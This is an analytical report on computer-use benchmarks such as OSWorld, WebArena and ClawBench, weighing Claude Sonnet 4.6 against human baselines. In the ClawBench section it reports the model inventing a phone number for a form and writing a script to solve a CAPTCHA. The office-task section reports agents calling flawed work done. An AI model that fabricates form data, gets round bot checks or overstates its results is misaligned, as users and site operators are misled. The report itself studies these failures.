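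The ranking of the leading models therefore changed over time. When Sonnet 4.6 came out, it was almost 8 points ahead of the published score for GPT-5.3-Codex. A few weeks later it was 1.5 points behind GPT-5.3-Codex and 2.5 behind GPT-5.4. After Anthropic's retest it was 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.4. Changes to the test set-ups raised scores by 6 to 9 points, more than the gaps between these three models, and each company was adjusting the set-up for its own model. The published scores can't establish which of the three was best at computer use, though they do show that all three were far ahead of GPT-5.2.

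OpenAPA, a system that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3% on the official leaderboard in April, but that is not a score for the model alone. By June, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a published score of 78.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 78.7%. Both are within half a point of Sonnet 4.6's revised score, so Sonnet 4.6, released in February, was still competitive with some of that summer's releases.

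### Single models on the official leaderboard

Xie and colleagues sort the leaderboard's entries into three types. A general model can chat or write programs as well as use a computer. A specialised model has been trained only to operate computers. An agentic framework, or agent system, organises one or more models into a workflow, often with one model planning the task and another finding where to click.

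The table shows the single models that scored at least as high as Sonnet 4.6 by 7 August 2026. None of them had separate access to code tools or to a text description of the screen.

| Single model | Developer | Score | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% | 1 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 83.4% | 1 August 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 80.7% | 9 July 2026 |
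| Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | 80.4% | 20 April 2026 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 75.2% | 8 June 2026 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Alibaba | 73.3% | 25 May 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 73.1% | 20 April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.1% | 8 March 2026 |

Sonnet 4.6 ranked first among single models when its result was published in March, almost 9 points ahead of Kimi K2.5. It held that position for about six weeks. Holo3 passed it by 8 points. Holo3 is a specialised model with only 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so doing well on these tasks didn't require a very large general model.

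The scores in the lower part of the table are close. Kimi K2.6 beat Sonnet 4.6 by one point, or fewer than four tasks, and each score comes from a single run.

The board also has no single-model results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini models. Anyone comparing those models with Sonnet 4.6 has to use the developers' own figures, which come from different set-ups.

### What an agent system adds

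The clearest example is Pointer, a commercial agent system that can both click and run code. Pointer scored 81.5% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 72.1% for the model alone. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with the larger Opus 4.7 raised Pointer's score by only 2.1 points. On this benchmark, the surrounding software made more difference than the choice between those two models. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from running code and how much from better planning or checking.

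Some systems also make several attempts at each task and choose the best one, so their scores aren't comparable with Sonnet 4.6's first-attempt rate. Agent S3, from the company Simular, scored 62.6% using GPT-5 when it made one attempt per task and 69.9% when it made ten. Ten attempts take much more computing, and a real task such as sending an email can't safely be done ten times.

The highest score on the board is 90.2%, from the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system that can run code, developed by a company in Zhejiang province. The result is from a single run and is dated 25 July 2026. In *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, a report for a Hangzhou news site, 赵 (2026) described it as the first time a Chinese team had topped the overall board. The agent beat Fable 5 by 4.2 points, but it is a model with added software, while Fable 5 worked alone.

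### Approaching the ceiling

By the summer of 2026, the best single models had similar scores. In a June table compiled from the developers' own documents, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 85.0%, and Opus 4.8 at 83.4%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so matching scores are expected. Two months later, the official results for Fable 5 and Opus 5 were in almost the same range.

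Epoch AI estimated that about a tenth of the tasks have serious errors. At scores around 85%, those tasks could make up a large share of the remaining failures, so a three-point lead is harder to interpret than it would be at 60%.

Developers and researchers have started to move to harder tests. The benchmark's website has directed visitors to OSWorld 2.0 since 26 June. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that helped fund OSWorld 2.0, reported that Anthropic used it to evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Epoch AI treats OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark with much longer tasks, so its scores can't be added to the series above.

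Even new tests of short office tasks can be too easy for the latest models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which agents had to complete using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% (*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, 8 December 2026). The firm looked for ways to make the tasks harder but found none that were fair and still separated the top models on browser use. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. When the firm gave the top models code tools in place of the browser, they scored 2 to 3 points higher at a third to half of the cost.

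## Is Sonnet 4.6 as good as a person at using a computer?

On short tasks, Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as computer science students using software that was new to them. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks in the original OSWorld study, and Anthropic reported 72.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote that the model "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans", which is consistent with these scores because the students were beginners. Nobody appears to have measured how skilled users would do on the same tasks.

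### The students behind the human score

Xie and colleagues tested computer science majors who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. The median time per task was 112 seconds, and a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. For comparison, the researchers also tried 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of website tasks, under the same conditions. The success rate on those was 88%, and the median time was 35 seconds.

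Xie and colleagues don't report how many students took part or how many tried each task, but their figures appear to be based on one result per task. Each program's percentage corresponds to a whole number of completed tasks, and these add up to 267 out of 369, or 72.36%. Averages over several students would probably have produced some fractions.

| Software | Tasks | Completed by students | Success rate |
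|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 38 | 80.85% |
| Chrome | 46 | 36 | 78.26% |
| Ubuntu itself | 24 | 18 | 75.00% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 17 | 73.91% |
| VS Code | 23 | 17 | 73.91% |
| Several applications together | 101 | 74 | 73.27% |
| GIMP | 26 | 19 | 73.08% |
| VLC | 17 | 12 | 70.59% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 29 | 61.70% |
| Thunderbird | 15 | 7 | 46.67% |

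Sonnet 4.6 outscored the students by about half a task. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the difference is too small to show that either is better.

Although the students and the model scored about the same, they may have succeeded at quite different tasks. If each completed about 72% of the tasks, the share that both completed could be as low as about 45%. Xie and colleagues saw such differences between people and an agent using the much weaker GPT-4V. People did better at erasing the highlighting in a document, while the agent did better at recording processor activity for 30 seconds, which takes one typed command.

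The human results vary by less than 5 points across the five broad categories of software that Xie and colleagues used, and they describe the results as consistent. Results for individual programs range more widely, from 47% to 81%. Thunderbird had only 15 tasks, so one student who struggled with the program could account for much of its low score.

The students completed 85% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and 50% of those that took longer. The researchers sorted the tasks by how long people took, so a student who got stuck on a simple task could have moved it into the longest group. The 50% figure therefore may not mean that people do badly on long tasks.

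### Why the students failed

Xie and colleagues give little explanation for the 102 failures. They mention that people often made careless mistakes in repetitive work, such as copying, pasting and editing many spreadsheet cells. This fits the low score in Calc, but they don't count the mistakes.

Epoch AI noted the lack of analysis and suggested that likely causes of the students' failures included unclear instructions, broken tasks, and low motivation to finish the difficult ones. It also suspected that many of the long times came from students learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. If Epoch AI is right, some of the failures reflect the test or the students' patience more than their ability.

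The students also took the test before its July 2025 repair, while Sonnet 4.6 took it afterwards. When XLANG Lab released the repaired edition, it still used "~72% from our original study" as its estimate of human performance, and the benchmark's website still gives 72.36%. No one appears to have published a test of people on the repaired tasks.

People would probably score higher if they were tested again, because the repair fixed graders that had rejected correct work. If the repaired test had passed 25 of the students' 102 failed attempts, they would have scored 79%, which is 6.6 points above Sonnet 4.6's February score and slightly above the 78.5% it reached in Anthropic's June retest. The 25 is only an illustration, because nobody has published how many of the students' failures were due to grading errors. Without that number, even the June score doesn't establish that the model had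 overtaken the students.

### Compared with someone who knows the program

The students' score shows how well a capable beginner does. An experienced user would presumably do better, since someone who edits images in GIMP every day already knows where to find the brightness control, while the students had to look for it. Sonnet 4.6 also had an advantage over the students, because its training data included public web pages, which contain many manuals and forum answers about programs like GIMP.

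Abhyankar and colleagues, who wrote out the steps a person needs for each OSWorld task, also carried out those steps on the virtual machine and passed all 369 tasks. They could use the forum answers that the tasks came from, and the reference files for some tasks, so this was more like an open-book exam than a test of skill. Still, it shows that the students' 72% was far from the limit of what people can do in these programs.

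Experience may also help with vague instructions. Epoch AI's two auditors found that the more they knew about the usual standards for slides, images or code, the less likely they were to find an instruction hopelessly ambiguous. An experienced office worker might therefore be better at guessing what a user means by "align the first textbox", as well as faster at finding the button.

*OSExpert* (March 2026) comes closest to comparing agents with experts. It has 113 tasks in the same environments as OSWorld, including GIMP and LibreOffice, but the tasks are more complex and combine more operations. The researchers set a standard for speed using people who knew the tasks and had practised them. Agents were slower and less consistent than these experts. Existing agents completed at most about 10% of the long tasks, while the researchers' own agent, which learns by exploring the software, completed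 around 30%.

This supports Anthropic's statement about skilled humans, but it is evidence about agents in general, not a score for Sonnet 4.6. The long tasks also differ from OSWorld's, so the 10% can't be compared with the 72.5%.

The human score also depends heavily on task difficulty. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software, people who had never used the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones, which took 10 to 20 times as long. *UI-CUBE* calls 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems. That seems wrong to me, since a beginner's score isn't a ceiling even for people. On OSWorld-Verified, several later models have scored well above the students.

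OSWorld's tasks may be too short to show the full advantage of expertise. According to Epoch AI, the tasks in the newer OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

### Compared with a colleague who can ask questions

A worker who doesn't understand a request can ask what it means, and can show the result to a colleague before calling it finished, but an agent in OSWorld has no one to ask. Xie and colleagues don't say whether the students could ask questions.

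Some of the tasks are unclear enough that a person would probably ask a question before starting. In one, the user wants to know which films in the "IMDB Top 30 list" they haven't seen, and Epoch AI's auditors couldn't work out which list this meant. In another, Chrome keeps opening a website called funbrain.com, and the user asks "What should I do?" A colleague might explain how to change the setting, but the agent has to change it to pass.

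The person and the model would probably both score higher if they could ask questions. The gap between them could widen or narrow, depending on whether the model noticed that it needed to ask. The same is true of checking the work, which neither score measures.

The available evidence compares Sonnet 4.6 with beginners working alone on short tasks. It gives some indirect support to the view that experts are better, but it doesn't cover a normal working relationship.

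### Speed and wasted steps

Abhyankar and colleagues compared agents from 2025 with OSWorld-Human, their list of the actions each task needs, to see how many steps the agents wasted. Two computer science graduate students compiled the list by hand, mostly from the forum answer or tutorial each task was based on, and checked each other's work. They used keyboard shortcuts but generally avoided scripts, which they considered beyond a typical user.

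The researchers then rescored the recorded runs of 16 agents. For each success, they divided the number of steps a person needed by the number the agent took, so a task that took a person 6 steps and the agent 12 counted as half a success. On this measure, the score of Agent S2 running Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 28.2%.

In a stricter version, the researchers counted a group of actions as one step if a person could do them without stopping to study the screen after each one, such as clicking on a text field, typing something and pressing Enter. Agent S2's score then fell to 17.4%. The researchers concluded that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

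In slides for a 2026 conference, Abhyankar and colleagues gave a higher range, 2.7 to 4.3 times. The slides still use older systems, so the increase doesn't mean that agents had become less efficient. The new scoring formula also penalises steps spent on tasks that the agent fails, which lowers Agent S2's score from 41.4% to 15.6%, or to 9.6% with grouped actions. Dividing 41.4 by those two scores gives 2.7 and 4.3, so the new range seems to include the penalty and probably overstates how many extra steps the agents took on tasks they completed.

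Each step was also slow. The researchers timed Agent S2 on 37 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan each action and review the previous one. Calls to the model for these two jobs took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the program. Clicking, typing and taking screenshots took a few percent. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the task history that the agent sent to the model grew with each step.

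The researchers give the example of an agent that took 12 minutes to change two paragraphs to double spacing. They say a typical user should need under 30 seconds, though this appears to be an estimate and not a timed result.

A longer manuscript by Abhyankar and colleagues adds a second system, GTA1. At each step, a model generates several possible actions and a judge model selects one. Planning and judging took 91% to 96% of GTA1's time. Both systems successfully created a user account with access to a single folder, but Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

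GTA1 also wasted many steps on clicks that missed. In one case it correctly planned to click a blue "Open" button in VS Code, but got the position wrong and kept trying until it had used all 100 steps. The paper attributes 23% of GTA1's failures to this kind of repetition.

According to the conference slides, a typical step takes 20 to 30 seconds. At that pace, even an agent that made no mistakes would need two to three minutes for the median OSWorld task, which has six actions. The students' median time was just under two minutes, including time spent learning unfamiliar software. Much of the agents' delay must therefore have come from unnecessary steps and from the slower calls late in a task.

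These timings don't apply directly to Sonnet 4.6. The best of the 16 agents scored 42.5% on OSWorld, and the newest Anthropic model among them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Sonnet 4.6. A model that clicks more accurately should repeat fewer steps. But Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% at maximum effort, which generally means more thinking and longer waits.

Researchers have begun to measure speed more systematically. *cua-speedrun* (September 2026), a benchmark, compares agents on success, time and cost. It identifies those that no other agent beats on all three, because the most accurate agent may be too slow or expensive for a given job.

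Anthropic's launch post doesn't include how long Sonnet 4.6 takes to complete computer tasks, so a customer choosing between the model and an employee would have to time both on the actual job. Speed matters a lot if someone is waiting for the result, but it may not matter much if the model can work overnight.

### How writers have used the comparison

The AI news site gentic.news called the human score of 72.4% a "human-expert baseline" and said about ten models had passed it. "Expert" is wrong, because the students who set that score were new to the software.

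On raw scores, Sonnet 4.6 had already matched the students, but the study didn't test competent operators of these programs. It therefore can't show that the model was approaching the level of a competent human operator, as Sagar Shankaran, the founder of CallSphere, wrote on the company's blog. He also wrote that the model was "nearly matching human performance", which was too cautious if the students are the comparison.

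Researchers also use the students' score as a general human standard. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a July paper, describes agents that score above 85% as "surpassing the human baseline". Their lead of more than 12 points is much more convincing than Sonnet 4.6's lead of half a task, and I expect most of it would remain if a new group of beginners were tested. It is still weak evidence of how agents compare with people who know the software.

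Anthropic was more careful, but it didn't publish measurements for its claims about people either. The launch post doesn't say how many early users saw "human-level capability", which people they were comparing the model with, or how often it made mistakes. It also gives no evidence for its statement that the most skilled humans were still ahead.

Anthropic was probably right that Sonnet 4.6 lagged behind "the most skilled humans", though it didn't specify whether it meant in accuracy, speed or the ability to handle difficult jobs. People with the answers at hand could pass every OSWorld task, and *OSExpert* found that agents did badly compared with practised users. Anthropic's Fable 5 later scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, so Sonnet 4.6 had plenty of room to improve.

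A fairly simple study could have tested whether Sonnet 4.6 is as good as a person at using a computer. Anthropic could have hired people who regularly use each program and given them the repaired tasks, with the same instructions and starting screens as the model. Several people would need to try each task so that the result didn't depend on one person's performance. The researchers would record success, time and mistakes, and have someone review the failures to separate human errors from faulty grading. A second round could let both the people and the model ask questions.

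With about 360 tasks and one attempt at each, a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance, so the study might not have detected a small advantage for the experts. The study would not have been very expensive, though, because one person working at the students' median pace could finish the whole benchmark in about 11 hours, plus extra time for the unusually long tasks.

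## How well does it fill in web forms and work across browser tabs?

Sonnet 4.6 did worse than people on websites. It completed 65.6% of the tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of websites that the tester runs on a private server, while people completed 78%. On ClawBench, which uses live shopping, booking and application sites, it completed 33.3%, the best result among eight models. Anthropic said that early users saw human-level ability with web forms, but that statement is based on customers' impressions, and no published test of the model confirms it.

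### What Anthropic and its customers reported

Anthropic said in its launch post that users found Claude Sonnet 4.6 human-level at navigating a complex spreadsheet and filling in a multi-step web form. It also mentioned "pulling it all together across multiple browser tabs", but it is unclear from the wording whether users thought that part was human-level too.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* quotes an unnamed customer who reported a score of 94% on "our insurance benchmark" and called Sonnet 4.6 the best model it had tested for computer use. VentureBeat identified the speaker as Jamie Cuffe, chief executive of Pace, but reported only that Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of any Claude model tested, so it may not have beaten models from other companies.

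Pace sells AI agents to insurers and brokers, and says they have completed more than 250,000 insurance workflows. It wrote the benchmark and ran the test. Neither quotation includes the number of tasks, the rule for passing or the other models' scores. Cuffe said such accuracy matters for submission intake, in which an insurer records a request for cover, and first notice of loss, in which it records a new claim. Both involve a lot of form-filling, so the figure is relevant to Anthropic's claim. But a company that automates the same few jobs every day can adapt its instructions and harness to them, so the model may not reach 94% on an unfamiliar form. If the figure counts whole workflows, staff would still have to find and correct about 60 in every 1,000.

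Will Harvey, co-founder of Convey, told VentureBeat that the model was "a clear improvement over anything else we've tested in our evals", but gave no figure. Another customer, quoted by Anthropic, praised its handling of branching tasks such as contract routing and choosing the right template, but didn't say whether the model did them through the screen.

These customers' reports are reasonable evidence that the model was better than earlier models at particular jobs. They don't show that it had human-level ability, because none of the customers compared it with a person.

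### What a form across three tabs involves

Suppose an office worker asks the model to register a new supplier, Halden Marine. The supplier's details are in one browser tab, the official company registry in a second, and the employer's four-page registration form in a third.

1. In the supplier's tab, the model reads the name, company number, delivery address, contact and bank account from the screenshot. It could misread a digit in small print, and nothing on the screen would warn it.
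2. In the registry, it searches for the company number. The registry gives the legal name as Halden Marine Supplies Ltd and lists a different address. The model has to notice both differences and work out which source the form needs. If it misread the number, the search may bring up another company, which gives it a chance to catch the mistake.
3. On page one of the form, it types the legal name and company number and chooses a business type from a menu. Choosing "Limited company" makes a new field appear for the date of incorporation. The registry shows 3 April 2016, but the form wants the month first. The model could overlook the new field or enter 4 March.
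4. Page two asks for a registered address and a delivery address. The model needs the registry for one and the supplier's page for the other. If it enters the same address twice, the form will still look complete.
5. Page three asks for the bank account, which the model last saw perhaps 30 steps earlier. If the harness has dropped that screenshot to save money, the model needs to go back to the supplier's tab and read the number again. Otherwise it may type a wrong number from memory.
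6. Page four shows a summary. The model should compare it with the two source tabs, because checking the summary against its own memory would miss anything it misread at the start. It then clicks "Submit" and looks for a confirmation number. If the form has rejected the bank account, the error message may be further up the page, out of view.

Even a low error rate matters on a form like this. If the model gets each of 30 fields right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get the whole form right about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). To get 94% of forms completely right, it would need about 99.8% accuracy on each field. Checking the summary page properly can correct some mistakes, so a model that checks its work may be more useful than one that reads slightly better but doesn't check.

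### WebArena

WebArena is the main test of website tasks in Sonnet 4.6's system card. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper about another computer-use agent, describes WebArena as having 812 tasks on six sites: GitLab (where programmers store code), Reddit, an online shop, the shop's management system, OpenStreetMap and Wikipedia. The tester hosts all six sites, so nothing the agent does affects a real shop or forum. The tasks include looking up and comparing information, filling in forms, and searching across one or two sites. Depending on the task, the grader checks the final web address, something on the final page, or the agent's answer.

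Anthropic gave the model screenshots and the DOM (a text description of the page), so this was not purely a test of clicking on the right spot. One model did all the work, with general instructions not written for these sites. Each of Anthropic's scores is the average of five runs.

| System | WebArena score | Type |
|---|---|---|
| WebTactix | 74.3% | Several agents |
| OAgent | 71.6% | Several agents |
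| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0% | One model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | One model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.3% | One model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | One model |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 58.1% | Not specified |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.1% | One model |

Anthropic pointed out that the multi-agent systems use custom harnesses and that many of the top systems also have instructions written for each website, so WebTactix's lead of almost 9 points doesn't show that it runs on a better model. A business that automates the same few sites could do this too, so the higher scores may be a better guide to what it could achieve.

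Anthropic also changed how WebArena grades answers that can be worded in several ways. A language model judges whether these answers match the reference. Anthropic replaced the original judge, GPT-4, with its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judge's instructions. The same judge graded all the Claude models, so comparisons among them should be fairly reliable. Comparisons with scores from elsewhere are less reliable because testers choose different judges. *Surfer 2*, for example, used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

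The 7.1-point gain over Sonnet 4.5 is probably real, though the evidence is weaker than the number of tasks suggests. If the 812 tasks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points. But *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that WebArena's makers generated them from only 241 templates. A template might ask for the total spent in a given month and produce one task for each of several months. If a model always passed or failed all the tasks from a template together, the standard error would be about 4.4 points. The true figure is likely somewhere in between, reduced somewhat because both models did the same tasks.

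Kerboua and colleagues also note that WebArena doesn't reset its websites between tasks. If an agent edits a product in the shop, the edit remains when the next task begins and can make that task easier, harder or impossible.

*WebATLAS* (2025), a paper on another web agent, puts people's success rate on the original WebArena at 78% and says that many of the tasks cannot be completed. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 12 points lower. In the OSWorld study, people completed 88% of a sample of 100 WebArena tasks, which would make the gap larger. Neither human figure was based on Anthropic's revised grader, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, Sonnet 4.6 was clearly behind people on WebArena, although it had tied with beginners on OSWorld's desktop tasks.

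Some of that gap could disappear on a test without faulty tasks. If every task that people failed was faulty, and Sonnet 4.6 passed none of those, it completed about 84% of the rest.

### The corrected edition

WebArena-Verified is a revised edition of WebArena in which auditors rechecked every task, reference answer and grader. They removed unclear success criteria and graders that rejected correct answers because of their wording. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, describes a deterministic evaluator that applies fixed rules to the agent's final response and its recorded interactions with the site, so the same run always gets the same mark. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) adds that the new edition's data is under version control, so later testers can use exactly the same tasks.

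Anthropic ran the benchmark five times, using the official prompts and grader and the same browser harness as before. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the full set, and Anthropic described its performance as state of the art. Anthropic's written claim about beating Opus 4.6 does not cover the benchmark's subset of 258 hard tasks.

Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 by 2.4 points on the original version, where a Claude model judged some of the answers, but fell behind under fixed grading rules. This suggests the two models were about equally good at these tasks, as they were on OSWorld-Verified, so customers have reason to prefer the cheaper Sonnet model.

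### Web search is a different skill

The system card also includes BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 fact-finding questions. Anthropic gave the model a search tool, a tool that fetches a page, and the ability to write code that calls both. The model never had to find a button, choose from a menu or submit anything, so the test has little to do with forms or tabs.

The score also rose when the model could search for longer. Sonnet 4.6 reached 64.69% with a limit of 1 million tokens, 69.67% with 3 million, and its best score of 74.01% (corrected from 74.72%) with 10 million. Longer searches help find obscure facts, but a long web form may time out, and a wrong submission can be difficult to undo.

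### Work that spans several sites

WebArena has few sites and limited work across them. *WebArena-Pro*, its November 2026 successor, comes closer to testing Anthropic's claim about tabs. Of its 300 tasks, 96 require the agent to use at least two of its 20 web applications. In one, the agent must find a support ticket about a failing VPN connection, then create a page in a note-taking application that summarises the ticket and names the person assigned to it. A task counts as complete only if the agent meets every criterion, and the test resets the applications before each task.

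The best agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the 300 tasks. Both models are far newer than Sonnet 4.6. The tasks include 79 that depend on audio or video, so the score doesn't measure work across sites alone. It suggests that web tasks across a wide range of applications were still difficult for the leading models nine months after Sonnet 4.6 came out.

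The harness may also have affected these results. The benchmark's generic agent did best with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, scoring 30.3% with each. The leaders also used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

### Forms on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant independent test of Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked people which websites they regularly use and what they do there, then turned the answers into 153 tasks on 144 live sites. The tasks include buying products, booking appointments and applying for jobs, and almost all end with the agent submitting something. They left out tasks that required a government ID or a code sent to a phone.

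The researchers blocked the last step of each of the 153 tasks so that agents wouldn't place real orders or send real applications. A person first completed each task while the software recorded it, and the researchers then identified the network request that carried out the last step. When an agent sent that request, the software saved its contents and blocked it before it reached the website. Everything up to that point happened on the real site, including its pop-ups, error messages and bot checks.

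| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

Sonnet 4.6 completed 51 of the 153 tasks. Each completed task cost about $22.50, including the money spent on failed ones. With so few tasks, its lead over Qwen 3.5 could be due to chance.

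Self-grading doesn't seem to have inflated Sonnet 4.6's score. The model judged the runs itself, but when Zhang and colleagues had people review the same runs, the reviewers passed slightly more of them (34.6%) and agreed with the model on 93.5% of verdicts.

Tasks were included only if human annotators completed them, so their 100% success rate isn't a fair human score. Speed is more informative, with annotators taking a median of 266 seconds and Sonnet 4.6 taking about 698 seconds on the runs it passed.

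Sonnet 4.6 did best on social and shopping sites, completing about 6 of 8 social tasks and 10 of 16 shopping tasks. It completed 2 of 13 travel tasks and none of the 8 job-search tasks. Job applications often have long forms, but some of the job sites also block bots, so it's unclear from these results which caused the failures.

To find out why Sonnet 4.6 failed, the researchers examined a sample of runs by hand.

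| Problem | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The site blocked the agent as a bot | 8 | Cloudflare's automatic check stopped it on Zotero |
| The run ended before the final submission | 7 | It left a car listing on AutoTrader half finished |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | It logged in to Instacart but never reached the checkout |
| It chose the wrong product | 4 | It ordered a different McNuggets item on DoorDash |
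| It kept repeating actions on a changing page | 3 | It took 1,204 actions on Airbnb |
| It invented details for a form | 2 | It gave Make-A-Wish a made-up phone number |

The cases add up to 29, from 26 runs, because some runs had more than one problem.

Bot checks are a poor test of whether a model can fill in a form. ClawBench started each run with a fresh browser profile, and a user's own browser, already logged in to the site, would probably trigger fewer of them. If the sample is typical, bot checks affected about 31 of the 102 failed tasks. Excluding those tasks would raise Sonnet 4.6's score to about 42%.

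Zhang and colleagues describe the runs that ended before submission as hesitation at the last step. Their main example is an order on the cosmetics site Soko Glam. The model found a cleanser and a serum, put both in the basket, went to the checkout and entered an email address and a name. The recording stops partway through the street address, 173 seconds into a 30-minute limit. The published record doesn't show the model deciding to stop, so a fault in the harness seems at least as likely as hesitation.

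The DoorDash case shows both a mistake by the model and a weakness in the grading. The task was to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece McNuggets with the fastest delivery. The model added an item called "20 Chicken McNuggets" and concluded that both items were correct. The judge objected because the human annotator had ordered two boxes of ten, but the model's choice fits the instruction better. The run still deserved to fail, because the checkout request lacked a required field and the order didn't go through.

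The phone number is a more worrying error for anyone delegating forms. It wasn't in the user's information, but the judge passed the run, so a form can count as completed in ClawBench and still contain something false. The researchers found this in a sample, so the number of such cases among all 51 passes is unknown.

Sonnet 4.6 usually did not give up early in the runs it failed. It made a median of 120 browser tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. About 17% of its runs reached the time limit without passing. On the writing site Overleaf, it spent part of its time writing a script to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, instead of working on the document.

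ClawBench results also depend on the one harness it used, OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified but only 6.5% on ClawBench, with a median of four browser tool calls per run. It seems to have stopped before doing much of the work, so its score may reflect how it worked with OpenClaw more than its skill with forms. Sonnet 4.6 could also do better in another harness. Still, it completed only a third of the everyday tasks, which is far below what Anthropic describes, and ClawBench is the closest independent test of that description.

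### Spreadsheets and office files in the browser

Anthropic's claim about spreadsheets has less direct evidence. The system card includes a finance test in which about 80% of the tasks produce spreadsheets, but the test gave the model code execution and other tools. It measures whether the model can build a good spreadsheet, which a model can do without scrolling through one on a screen.

The 52-task office test by Artificial Analysis, on which the top models scored 98%, is much closer to the claim, but the firm's discussion covers newer models, not Sonnet 4.6. The web version of Office draws much of its interface as an image, so spreadsheet cells don't appear as text in the page's code and the agent has to read every number from screenshots. A script then checks the saved file item by item and gives partial credit, so the 98% is an average score, not the share of files that were perfect.

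The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks that required following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra 99.9%. Several models, including Opus 5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misread values caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by the seven models that the firm audited. In the supplier example, reading the company number correctly would be harder for these newer models than typing it into the form.

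The agents also rarely noticed their mistakes. The firm told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agents reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

Running a task again doesn't reliably fix the problem. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. If the model misread a value the same way each time, comparing two runs would miss the error, so a person or a separate program would have to check the entries against the original.

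How much money code tools saved over the browser varied by model and task. The average attempt cost GPT-6.1 Terra $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, compared with $0.94 and $2.90 for Opus 5.5. The savings were larger on a set of long banking tasks with many source files, where code cost about 80% less for Terra and 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

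## What happens on computer tasks that take hours?

Sonnet 4.6 rarely finishes computer tasks that take hours. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark from June 2026, has workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reported that Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% of them in full, compared with 72.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified. It usually got part of the way, with an average partial score of 41.5%. The best model in those first tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6%. By early December, the highest full-completion rate on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was 44.3%, from Claude Opus 5.

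### How small errors add up

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task, as it does with the number of fields in a form. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability r completes an n-step task with probability rⁿ. Tasks in the original OSWorld take agents about 30 steps, so a 72.5% success rate implies that r is 0.725^(1/30), or about 98.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that gets 98.9% of steps right would complete a task of that length only about 3% of the time.

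The assumptions are crude. An agent can recover from many errors, for example by noticing that a menu didn't open and clicking again. Errors can also cluster, because an agent that misreads one rule in an expenses policy may get every line of the claim wrong. Long tasks also involve difficulties that short ones don't, such as remembering a figure from 200 steps earlier.

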